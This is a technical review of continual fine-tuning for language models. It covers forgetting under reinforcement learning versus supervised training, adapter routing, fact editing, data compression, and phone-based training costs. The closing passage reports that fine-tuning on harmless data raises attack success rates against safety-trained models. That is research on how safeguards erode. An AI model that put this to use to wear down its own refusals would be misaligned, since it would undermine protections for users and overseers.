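$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr],\qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr],$$

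where $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_\beta$ is the outside source of answers, and the advantage $A$ is an answer's score relative to the model's other answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The average score is 0.25, so before any rescaling the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has minus 0.25.

If all four trial answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to teach a fact the model would never guess. It also needs a reliable scorer, and generating the trial answers takes a lot of computation.

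The evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning is fairly good. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with a range of settings for each method, and ran six general tests on them. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the general tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting across several models and tasks. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after training a model on seven image-and-text tasks in a row, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning did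 negligible damage to instruction-following.

Researchers agree less about the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. They tested this by training a small network to respond to a handwritten even digit with any even digit, and to an odd one with any odd digit. Supervised labels imposed an arbitrary choice among the correct digits, while reinforcement learning let the network keep the answers it was already most likely to give. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate task, recognising clothes, and 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models.

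In the same toy task, the researchers worked out which correct labels would make the network diverge least from its original behavior. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that the choice of answers to train on matters more than the training algorithm. The finding would also be useful in practice, because an operator can measure the divergence without any old data.

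However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which the model trained by reinforcement learning had the larger divergence but kept more of its earlier abilities and internal circuits. The divergence is probably a useful warning sign, but the evidence doesn't justify using it instead of testing old abilities.

Supervised fine-tuning does not always do worse than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B, which is from a different model family than Qwen3-32B, forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B also scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside the model's training data.

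Training on the model's own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting, either. SDPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model acts as its own teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced it, reported a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO, the more established method. But *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO over a series of tasks and sometimes collapsed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain that the teacher changes along with the student, so errors can reinforce themselves. Both results may be right, because the first paper tested forgetting with only one new task. The second paper's result is more relevant to an operator planning many updates.

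### CaLLM: separate adapters chosen by a router

Another approach is to give each kind of work its own adapter, so that training on code can't alter the weights used for customer complaints. The system then has to choose an adapter for new data. CaLLM, by Celik and colleagues, does this by comparing the data with each adapter's prototype, a stored vector that summarises the adapter's training data. In streaming use, it handles each chunk of 40 examples as follows.

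1. Embed the chunk. The system runs a sample of the prompts through the original model with all adapters switched off, and averages the numbers in the last layer into a single vector $e$.
2. Measure the distance from $e$ to each prototype $p_i$, using $d_i = 1 - \dfrac{e\cdot p_i}{\|e\|\,\|p_i\|}$. Vectors that point in the same direction have a distance of zero.
3. Choose an adapter. If the nearest prototype lies within a threshold $\eta$, reuse its adapter and move the prototype halfway towards $e$. If it doesn't and the pool has room, create a new adapter with $e$ as its prototype. If the pool is full, repurpose the adapter that has the lowest usage count.
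4. Score the chosen adapter on the chunk before training. For a new adapter, the score comes from the original model.
5. Train the adapter on the chunk once, then move on.

Here $\eta$ is a distance, not the learning rate. By default, the threshold is half the distance between the nearest prototype and that prototype's closest neighbour, so it shrinks as the pool fills up. Only one adapter is active at a time, so training takes about the same resources as with a single adapter. When the model answers questions, the system picks the nearest adapter without changing anything.

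### Results on TRACE-8 and CITB-19

Celik and colleagues used a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B. TRACE-8 has eight very different tasks, including code completion, science questions, arithmetic and summarising meetings, and CITB-19 has nineteen dialogue tasks. In the main experiments, the tasks arrived one at a time as complete datasets. The averages below come from the paper's final task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, because its text and tables disagree on some averages.

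| Method | TRACE-8 | CITB-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| One adapter, no remedy | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Replay | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| oLoRA, which keeps tasks' changes at right angles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| TreeLoRA, which groups tasks by gradient | 0.43 | not reported |
| CaLLM | 0.41 | 0.31 |

On TRACE-8, CaLLM showed almost no forgetting, with a backward transfer of +0.01, compared with −0.21 for a single adapter without any remedy. Its accuracy on science questions was 0.81, up from the original model's 0.35, but a single run reported in an appendix reached only 0.56, so results may vary a good deal between runs. The paper's table lists TreeLoRA's average as 0.39, below CaLLM's, but TreeLoRA's eight scores average 0.43. TreeLoRA was much better than CaLLM at arithmetic and much worse at code.

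On CITB-19, CaLLM beat the other training methods on 13 of the 19 tasks but scored lower on average than the original model. On a task of classifying flight-booking dialogues, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.36. Separate adapters prevent one task from damaging another, but training can still make the model worse at the task itself. Celik and colleagues suggest that Gemma was already good at dialogue. Gemma had also generated the training examples itself, which may have contributed. CaLLM always uses the nearest adapter, so it needs the option of using none when the original model does better.

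The results for replay are hard to believe. Replay is the most widely used remedy, yet it did worse than no remedy on both benchmarks, and retuning the learning rate and training length helped only slightly. The buffer may have been too small, or the implementation may have been faulty. Either way, the table is weak evidence against replay and weak evidence that CaLLM is better.

In the streaming test, Celik and colleagues fed CaLLM 500 chunks from TRACE-8 in random order. Its running average score rose from about 0.29 to 0.40. The stream was easy in one respect, because each task recurred about every eight chunks. In a real stream, a subject might not come up again for months.

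### When a new skill overwrites a rare one

Repurposing limits the size of the pool, but it erases what the chosen adapter had learned. For example, a support assistant might have room for three adapters. It has used the one for refunds 40 times, the one for deliveries 25 times and the one for customers with screen readers twice. Then a chunk about a new loyalty scheme arrives. Its nearest prototype is refunds, at a distance of 0.20. The closest neighbour of refunds is deliveries, 0.30 away, so the threshold is half that, 0.15. The chunk is too far from refunds to share its adapter and the pool is full, so CaLLM overwrites the least-used adapter, the one for customers with screen readers.

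The rule also resets the usage count to 1, which makes the newest adapter the most likely to be replaced next. If another unfamiliar subject appears immediately, it will overwrite the adapter for the loyalty scheme. Two rare subjects could keep replacing each other this way, and neither would accumulate much training.

Celik and colleagues argue that the router prevents such losses in practice by grouping similar tasks. Their experiments can't really establish this, because the main runs had about as many adapters as tasks and none of the tasks was rare. When they gave CaLLM fewer adapters and complete datasets in sequence, sharing adapters became a problem. Backward transfer on TRACE-8 fell to -0.19 with four adapters and -0.25 with two. In the streaming test, four adapters scored higher than eight (0.42 versus 0.39), possibly because related tasks that alternate in the same adapter act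 as replay for each other. But the difference is small, and each score comes from a single run.

An operator could archive a displaced adapter instead of overwriting it, because adapters take up little space. The archive would still grow as the stream continues.

### Sparse updates

Instead of adding an adapter for each subject, Lin and colleagues change only the few weights most specific to the new data. Their model has a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which each word fragment looks up a few dozen at a time. The method counts how often the current batch uses each slot, compares this with 1,000 batches of general web text, and scores slot $i$ as

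$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n_i$ is how many of those use the slot at all. A slot that appears in every background batch scores zero, because $\log(1001/1001) = 0$. One that appears in only nine has a second factor of about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment.

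Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. Full fine-tuning reduced the model's score on a separate set of general questions by 89%, LoRA by 71% and sparse updating by 11%. The model also learned more of the new facts with sparse updating. Such narrow batches are unusually damaging to ordinary training, so the gap would probably be smaller with more varied data. When the model learned from documents instead, it learned equally well with the best versions of all three methods, but still forgot less with sparse updating.

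The method works without marked task boundaries, but it needs a memory layer, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to models that had already finished pre-training, and also reports minimal forgetting. In both versions, the scores protect slots that the background text uses, so slots for a skill missing from that text may be overwritten.

### Editing single facts

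Direct editing is narrower still. For the prompt "The coach of Paris Saint-Germain is", an editor records the vector $k$ that the model computes at the end of the club's name. It then searches for an output vector $v$ that would make the model say "Luis Enrique". Finally it changes one of the model's weight matrices from $W_0$ to $W_0+\Delta$ so that $k$ produces something close to $v$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write the aim as minimising

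$$\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda_2\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|^2.$$

$K_1$ and $V_1$ contain the vectors for all the edits, while $K_0$ and $V_0$ contain a sample of existing associations to preserve. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two aims. If all the edits are available at once, a formula gives the best $\Delta$ directly.

Edits are harder to make one by one than in a batch. On Llama 3 8B, two leading methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed within 2,000 sequential edits. The model lost both the edited facts and general language ability, whereas 10,000 edits in one batch still worked. Other groups have seen the same pattern. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found marked deterioration in older methods by 4,000 edits, and *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) found that MEMIT and other methods damaged general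 abilities over the course of 10,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues trace the failure to growth in the weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper limit on the size of the matrix rises in proportion to the number of edits. If the method takes account of past keys, as AlphaEdit does, the limit rises only logarithmically. They then derive a rule for single edits that reproduces the batch answer exactly and has a fixed limit. It simplifies to

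$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\,(v - W_j k)\,k^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1},$$

where $v - W_jk$ is the error the current matrix makes on the new fact, and $A_{j+1}$ is a running sum over the preserved keys and every edited key so far. The sum stays the same size however many edits it includes, so the operator doesn't have to store them all. The exact match holds when the method edits one layer, or several independently. In methods where a change to an early layer affects later ones, the result can differ from the batch answer.

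The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, a standard set of invented facts for testing editors.

| Test | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited questions | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| The same questions reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Unrelated questions with unchanged answers | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The model did not collapse, which is an improvement. But it gave the new answer to only about half of the reworded questions, and nearly all its answers to unrelated questions changed. Since MMLU scores hardly changed, either the damage is limited to questions like those in CounterFact or the test of unrelated questions is very strict. The model did better on a second dataset, ZsRE, scoring 84.5% on reworded questions and 37.2% on unrelated ones after 10,000 edits. Neither result supports a claim that an edit changes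 only the intended fact.

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reaches 20,000 edits in 200 steps, using a normalisation procedure that keeps new changes nearly at right angles to old ones. Without this procedure, performance collapses immediately.

The batch formula treats every past edit as still correct, which causes a problem when a fact is revised again. If one edit sets the world's richest person to Ellison and a later one sets it to Musk, both may have the same $k$ but different values of $v$, and the best fit is a compromise between them. To avoid this, the operator has to keep a record of the old edit and remove it from the running sums before adding the new one.

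### Choosing which examples to learn from

A deployed assistant may produce far more text than its operator can afford to train on. The usual solution is to select a small set of real examples. OLGA, the method Pakdamansavoji and colleagues propose, mostly writes new ones instead. It searches for a few synthetic examples that would push the weights in the same direction as the full data, by minimising

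$$1-\cos\bigl(\nabla L(D_{\text{syn}}),\,\nabla L(D_{\text{real}})\bigr).$$

The solver represents each synthetic example as continuous numbers, adjusts them, and periodically replaces them with the nearest real words. The resulting text is readable but odd. For example, the solver produced a complaint about a teacher's boring lecture from a set of film reviews.

Earlier versions of this technique needed a correct label for every example. OLGA needs the data only in groups, which can come from existing records or automatic clustering. For each group $g$, it finds the next words $v$ that the original model expects more often there than in the data overall:

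$$\mathrm{PMI}(v,g)=\log\bar p_g(v)-\log\bar p(v)$$

Here $\bar p_g$ and $\bar p$ are the model's average predictions within the group and across all the data. To calculate gradients, the method replaces the label with the 100 highest-scoring words, weighted by their probability in the group.

For a stream, OLGA compresses each new block of 50 examples to five, combines these with the five already in memory, and compresses the ten back to five. It then fine-tunes the model on those five. Every compression targets the gradient at the model's original weights, so the memory represents the whole stream so far.

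Pakdamansavoji and colleagues tested this on five datasets for classifying sentiment or emotion, using phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights. Averaged over the whole stream, accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with the best method of selecting real examples, though on one dataset it was 4.2 points lower. Picking 50 of 1,000 examples at random and compressing only those was about 30% faster than compressing all 1,000, with little loss of accuracy. But it still took about 450 seconds, while selection alone took less than six.

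"Label-free" needs some qualification. If the groups match the categories the model has to learn, the grouping supplies much of the information that labels would. The researchers also kept the most accurate checkpoint from each training run, and identifying it requires labelled data. OLGA reproduces the overall direction of the data and has no check on whether the data are true or worth learning.

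### Unmarked streams and long sequences

Most of these methods rely on information that a live stream may not supply. Coleman, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning*, distinguish tests in which the model knows which task a question belongs to from harder tests in which it must work this out. They also describe streams with blurred boundaries, where new tasks overlap old ones. CaLLM works out the task for itself, but every chunk in its tests came from a single task. If half of a chunk were code and half were complaints, their average might not be close to either prototype, and the system could create an adapter for a mixture that never occurs again.

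Sparse updating handles unmarked boundaries better, but it still trains on all incoming text as if it were correct. Supervised methods need good answers to learn from, and reinforcement learning needs a score. OLGA reduces the need for labels in classification, but nobody has shown that it works for open-ended conversation, where there may be no fixed categories and many acceptable answers.

The sequences are also short, as in the Berkeley comparison. OLGA's streams had at most ten steps, CaLLM's had 500 chunks, and the main experiments in *RL's Razor* added one new task to each model. Editing experiments are longer, but an operator making 100 edits a day would pass 10,000 in just over three months. MEMIT and AlphaEdit appeared to work for at least the first several hundred edits and then failed, so good results over a short sequence are weak evidence that a method will keep working over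 a long one.

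## What a phone or small server can afford

Most remedies for forgetting need more memory or computation than plain fine-tuning, because they use stored examples, a second model or extra trial answers. A phone can barely handle even plain fine-tuning of a model with 3 billion weights, since memory, heat and battery charge each limit it. A small server has no battery limit, but it may still train more slowly than new data arrive.

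### Where the memory goes

A device that only runs a model needs memory for the weights and little else. Training also requires memory for gradients, optimizer values and activations. Optimizer values are running averages of past gradients, usually two per weight, that set the size of each weight update. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer computes from the text. The software keeps them because backpropagation, which calculates gradients from the last layer back to the first, needs each layer's activations when it reaches that layer.

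In a common setup, fully fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights takes 48 GB of memory, not counting activations. This comes to 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 8 for its optimizer values and 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, kept so that rounding doesn't erase small updates. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) gives a similar ratio for BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights and needs almost 3,000 GB.

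| Item | Full fine-tuning | Adapter, 4-bit weights, recomputed activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with any precise copy | 18 GB | 1.7 GB |
| Gradients | 6 GB | under 0.1 GB |
| Optimizer values | 24 GB | under 0.1 GB |
| Activations | about 10 GB | about 0.6 GB |
| Other working memory | about 2 GB | about 2 GB |
| Total | about 60 GB | about 4.2 GB |

The last two items are estimates for one 1,024-token text, based on measurements in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026).

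No single technique saves enough memory. Using an adapter removes nearly all the gradients and optimizer values, because only its small matrices are trained, but that still leaves about 18 GB. Storing the frozen weights as 4-bit codes reduces the total to about 14 GB, most of it activations. Gradient checkpointing then discards most of the activations and recomputes them during backpropagation.

The model has 36 blocks, each a short stack of layers. If the software saves its place once every $K$ blocks, peak memory is

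$$M(K) = \frac{aL}{K} + bK + c,$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks, $a$ is the size of one saved input (8.1 MB), $b$ is the size of the activations inside one block (282 MB), and $c$ is everything else, including the weights (3.61 GB). The minimum is at $K=\sqrt{aL/b}\approx 1$, so the software should save at every block. The recomputation lowers training speed to between 77% and 85% of what it would otherwise be.

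The number of weights an adapter trains is a poor guide to how much memory it needs. *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) gives the example of IA3, which trains about 0.003% of a model's weights but had a peak memory use of 32 GB, among the highest of the methods compared. IA3's weights act on every token's activations, so the software has to store those activations.

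A small server can fine-tune much larger models with the same techniques. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), adapters on quantized weights made it possible to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48 GB graphics processor (GPU).

### Why adapters save only a third of the arithmetic

In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by its weights $W$ to get outputs $Y=XW$. Backpropagation then needs two more products of about the same size:

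$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}\,W^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}.$$

The left product carries the error back to earlier layers, and the right one gives the gradient of the weights. If $W$ is frozen, the software can skip the right product, but it still has to compute the left one because adapters in earlier layers need the error to learn. An adapter therefore reduces the number of large products per layer from three to two. With checkpointing, each layer also repeats its forward product, so the saving falls from a third to about a quarter.

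Geyko and colleagues found that the frozen model accounted for at least 93% of each training step on their phone, so making the adapter smaller barely speeds up training. Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 32 quadrupled the number of trained weights but reduced speed by only 8% to 10%.

It helps more to put adapters only in the later blocks, because backpropagation can stop at the earliest block that has one. Adapting the last 24 of the 36 blocks made training 34% to 45% faster. In a server test where the model tagged films as a particular user would, accuracy was 47.6%, compared with 48.8% when all 36 blocks had adapters. But the average user lost a third of the benefit of a personal adapter, which is a larger loss than one would guess from the overall accuracy.

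### A training run on an iPhone 17 Pro

The phone study used SmolLM3-3B, an open model, with 4-bit weights and a rank-8 adapter. A server first trained an adapter on many people's records to teach the model the task, then merged that adapter into the model. The phone then trained a second adapter on one person's history.

In the long runs, the model read a user's product review and predicted its star rating. The five histories contained 405, 448, 500, 550 and 987 reviews and belonged to five of the 100 users with the longest histories among those the server hadn't trained on. Each example included up to four of the user's earlier reviews, and training went through each history three times, one example at a time.

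iOS, the iPhone's operating system, stops any app that uses too much memory, without publishing the limit. The largest run that survived used 5.7 GB, which puts the limit near 6 GB on a phone with 12 GB installed. Without checkpointing, iOS stopped training at 512 tokens, a length that 89% of the records exceed. With it, training reached 1,024 tokens at 4.1 GB. An 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-8B, could train only on texts of up to 256 tokens, too short for nearly all the records.

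A phone can train a model in less memory if training is allowed to take longer. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025) describes a method that keeps the weights and saved activations in an iPhone 15 Pro Max's storage and loads each block only when needed. Training a 3-billion-weight model this way used 662 MB of memory, but one step on a 256-token text took 18 seconds. A step on a text of similar length took about 3.6 seconds on the iPhone 17 Pro, even before Geyko and colleagues repaired its software.

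### Heat and background limits

The phone began at 166 tokens per second, and half of the eventual slowdown happened within about six minutes. It then settled at 83 to 89 tokens per second for the rest of each run. It probably slowed because iOS lowered the chip's clock speed to stop it overheating.

Resting the phone slowed training overall. Pausing for three seconds after every step let the phone cool and made each step faster, but the phone completed only 78% to 79% as many steps per hour as it did with continuous training. Alternating ten minutes of training with two minutes of rest raised this to 88% to 89%. Geyko and colleagues suggest that this is because power rises faster than clock speed, so short, fast bursts do less work for the same heat than slow, steady training.

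The training app also has to stay open on the screen. On this phone, iOS cut off an app's access to the GPU within seconds of the user switching to another app. The 405-record run took about two hours plugged in and the 987-record run over seven, and switching apps during either would have interrupted training. Apple chose this restriction, and the hardware does not require it. Android lets some work continue in the background, but the researchers did not test training on an Android phone.

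### A faulty kernel

Before the repair, the backward pass took roughly four times as long as the forward pass, although by calculation it should have taken only twice as long. The extra time came from MLX, Apple's software for running and training models, which was using a slow general-purpose kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) for the backward pass.

Because of quantization, the backward pass needs its own kernel. Each stored weight is $w = sq+\beta$, where $q$ is the 4-bit code and 64 neighbouring weights share the scale $s$ and offset $\beta$. The forward pass reads the weights along these groups, so it can add up 64 products and then multiply by $s$ once. The backward pass reads across the groups, so the scale changes at every step.

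MLX already contained a fast kernel for this purpose, but no code called it. The kernel calculated the positions of weights and scales for the wrong layout, and it could read and write outside its assigned memory. After the repair, training a complete adapter for the 405-record history took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 and used 26.2 kilojoules (kJ) instead of 39.3. Training loss followed almost the same path with both kernels, which is good evidence that the repair did not change what the model learned.

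MLX now uses the repaired kernel by default. Of ten other software packages the researchers examined, only ExecuTorch had a fast kernel for this step, added in July 2026. Better software may therefore speed up other phones by a similar amount.

### How good the adapters were

The phone-trained adapters were about as good as server-trained ones. In the film-tagging test, which had 3,302 questions from 100 users, personal adapters raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6% when trained on the phone and to 48.8% when trained on a server. Server-trained adapters that used a different user's history added only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from the user's own habits.

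However, the average user gained only 2.7 points. The overall figure is higher because it gives more weight to users with many test questions. The eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while the others gained between 0 and 4. Half of the users had 36 records or fewer. A typical adapter took three minutes to train.

The evidence is weaker for the product reviews used in the hours-long runs. The researchers tested rating adapters only on a server, with about one question per user, and the average error fell from 0.223 to 0.205 stars. This is a small improvement for a run that uses half a battery charge. Personal adapters raised scores by less than one point on news categories and headlines, and slightly lowered them on two writing tasks. None of these tests would show whether an adapter had weakened something else, such as the model's refusals.

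### What one battery charge buys

Because throttled speed and power both stay nearly constant, the cost of a run depends almost entirely on its length in tokens. Training took about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token. With three passes over the data, a charge of $E$ joules pays for

$$n = \frac{E}{3\times 0.04}$$

new tokens. The battery's rated 55.6 kJ gives about 460,000. In practice the phone shut down after training had used 51.6 kJ, since the screen and the rest of the phone also need power, and that gives about 430,000.

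| History | Tokens over three passes | Energy used for training | Result on battery power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 records | 0.64 million | 26.2 kJ | finished, using 47% of a charge |
| 550 records | 1.11 million | 44.4 kJ | finished, using 80% of a charge |
| 987 records | 2.35 million | 51.6 kJ | shut down after 55% of the steps |

The longest history would have needed about 94 kJ, or 1.8 full charges. The number of records does not predict energy use well, because the average example ranged from about 530 to 950 tokens across the five histories. At those lengths, one charge covers between 450 and 820 records. The token counts include the earlier reviews in each prompt, so one charge covers less than 430,000 tokens of new writing from the user.

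Small updates are practical on a phone. If a phone collects 10,000 tokens of training text a day, three passes over that text would take under six minutes and use 1.2 kJ, about 2% of a charge. But a model trained only on the new text may forget the old. If the phone retrained every night on a history as long as the 405-record one, it would use about half a charge each time, and more as the history grew. As a compromise, it could replay one stored example for each new one, which would use about 4% of a charge per day.

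Geyko and colleagues trained each adapter once, so their results don't show how well an adapter would work after a year of daily updates. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous learning on the device as a problem for future research. Testing each new version would also use battery charge.

### When data arrive faster than training

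A phone that learns only from its owner's writing can probably keep up on average. A small server that learns from thousands of users may not. Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, express the problem as a ratio. Examples arrive at $r$ per second in batches of $b$, and the device can do $P$ training operations per second. The computing available per batch, the load $\rho$ and the average number of batches skipped per update are

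$$F_{\text{avail}}=\frac{Pb}{r},\qquad \rho=\frac{F_{\text{req}}}{F_{\text{avail}}},\qquad S=\max(0,\rho-1),$$

where $F_{\text{req}}$ is the computing the method needs per batch. If a server receives 300 tokens a second and can train on 100, then $\rho=3$ and it skips two batches for every one it learns from.

The server could queue the extra data instead, but the queue would grow by 200 tokens a second. After an hour it would hold 720,000 tokens, and the model would be learning from data that arrived 40 minutes earlier. The delay would keep growing until the storage ran out.

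Researchers long ignored this constraint by pausing the data stream until training finished. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) tested methods without pausing the stream. The model had to guess which of 712 regions each of 39 million dated photographs came from. Data arrived as fast as simple replay could train on it, so methods that needed more computation had to skip batches.

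Simple replay reached 20.3% accuracy, the highest of the seven methods. GSS, which chooses a varied set of examples to store and needs about six times as much computing, reached 9.1%. The ranking depends partly on the decision to match the stream to replay's speed, so the researchers also slowed the stream to let each slower method train on all the data, and gave replay extra training steps to equalize the computing. Replay still beat every method it was compared with, GSS by 17 points. The researchers also describe another 2023 study, by Prabhu and colleagues, which fixed the amount of computing in ordinary continual learning and also found that simple replay beat most earlier methods.

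Replay also becomes less accurate when computing is scarce enough. In one of Arockiaraj and colleagues' tests, which sorted images into 100 categories, its accuracy fell from 28.6% to 19.4% when a smaller computing budget meant training on every sixth batch instead of every second. With language models, replay nearly doubled training time in Celik and colleagues' experiments, so if data arrived as fast as training without replay could handle, training with replay would miss almost half of it.

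DuoCL avoids skipping by separating cheap learning from expensive learning. The model has to compute a set of features $F$ for each image to make its prediction. DuoCL adds these to two running sums, $G \leftarrow G+F^{\top}F$ and $C \leftarrow C+F^{\top}Y$, where $Y$ contains the correct labels. The weights of the last layer then come straight from a formula,

$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}C,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. Meanwhile, a slower process trains the rest of the model on a sample of recent images. This changes the features, so DuoCL estimates the change from the sample and corrects the old sums. On the 100-category test, accuracy was 36.5% with the smallest budget and 36.6% with the largest.

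This is a strong result for image classifiers, but a language model would be harder to update this way. DuoCL needs a correct label for every input soon after the prediction, and its formula sets only the last layer's weights.

*CLaaS* (2026), a newer paper on language models, takes a different approach to delay. It describes a system that answers users and trains at the same time. The system stores new conversations in a fixed-size buffer and drops the oldest when the buffer is full. It also drops any conversation that has waited through more than a set number of updates, because a much older version of the model wrote its answers. These rules keep the training data recent, but they can discard the only example of a rare request.

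OLGA, which compresses a stream into a few synthetic examples, does the same amount of work at every step however long the stream has run. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues point out that repeatedly compressing the whole history would take more work each time. But even a constant amount of work is too much if each step takes longer than the interval between blocks of data. Language models lack a test like that of Ghunaim and colleagues, in which the stream keeps moving while each method computes, so that slower methods are penalized.

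### Training only the last layer

If only the last layer is trained, backpropagation can stop there and the other layers only need to run forwards. In *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026) tried this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with an added chip designed only to run models, not train them. The chip ran the frozen layers with 8-bit weights, and the main processor trained the last layer.

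For ResNet18, an older image classifier, training time on a 100-category test fell from 93 to 6 milliseconds per image and energy use fell by 93%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But FastViT, a newer design, fell from 71% to 50% accuracy on the same test because its 8-bit version produced worse features for the last layer to learn from.

The method does not improve the features. It also saves less on a language model, because the last layer has to score every token in a large vocabulary. Song and Tang found that this layer was the bottleneck for both memory and time.

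### Training without backpropagation

A device can estimate a gradient without a backward pass. MeZO, the best-known method, nudges all the trained weights by a small amount $\epsilon$ in a random direction $z$, measures the loss, nudges them the opposite way and measures again:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+\epsilon z)-L(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z$$

Zeroth-order optimization needs only two forward passes per step and no stored activations. However, each step tests only whether one random change to the weights helps, so training needs many more steps than with backpropagation.

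Song and Tang compared MeZO with backpropagation on the same models. With a 3-billion-weight model, a MeZO step took 10 seconds and used 554 MB, compared with 18 seconds and 662 MB for backpropagation. But MeZO still had a higher loss after 100,000 steps than backpropagation had after 1,000. At those speeds, the 1,000 backpropagation steps would take five hours on the phone, and the 100,000 MeZO steps would take nearly twelve days. Improved versions of MeZO converged faster but still did worse than backpropagation.

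*On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) is more favourable to training without backpropagation. It finds that, given enough time, this method can be more accurate than backpropagation within the same amount of memory, because the memory it saves leaves room for a larger model. This may matter on very small devices, but on a recent phone, Song and Tang's version of backpropagation needs so little extra memory that the case for MeZO looks weak.

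### Sharing the work

A phone can also leave part of the training to a server. *MobiLLM* (2025) notes that fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-weight model in batches of 16 takes more than 70 GB of memory, while phones typically have 4 to 12 GB. In its design, the phone runs the frozen model forwards and sends the activations to a server, which trains a small side network. The phone therefore avoids the backward pass and the memory it requires.

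Split training requires the phone to connect to a server for every update. The user's text stays on the phone, but Geyko and colleagues cite work showing that someone with the activations can reconstruct the input, so split training only partly keeps personal data on the device.

In federated learning, many phones train on their own data and send their weight changes or gradients to a server, which combines them into one shared model. This gives the provider a single model to test, and users with little data benefit from everyone else's. But each phone still has to train, so the limits on memory, heat and background use remain. Combining the changes also tends to average out the personal habits that produced most of the gain in the film-tagging test. A provider could add a small personal adapter on each phone, but it would then again be distributing models that it cannot test individually.

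## How harmless training data can weaken safety training

Fine-tuning can make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, after fine-tuning safety-trained models on ordinary instructions and answers. A filter that removes harmful text lets this kind of data through. Later experiments found the same effect in newer models, but its size varies widely and no explanation is fully satisfactory.

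### How much safety a harmless update can cost

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave the models 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

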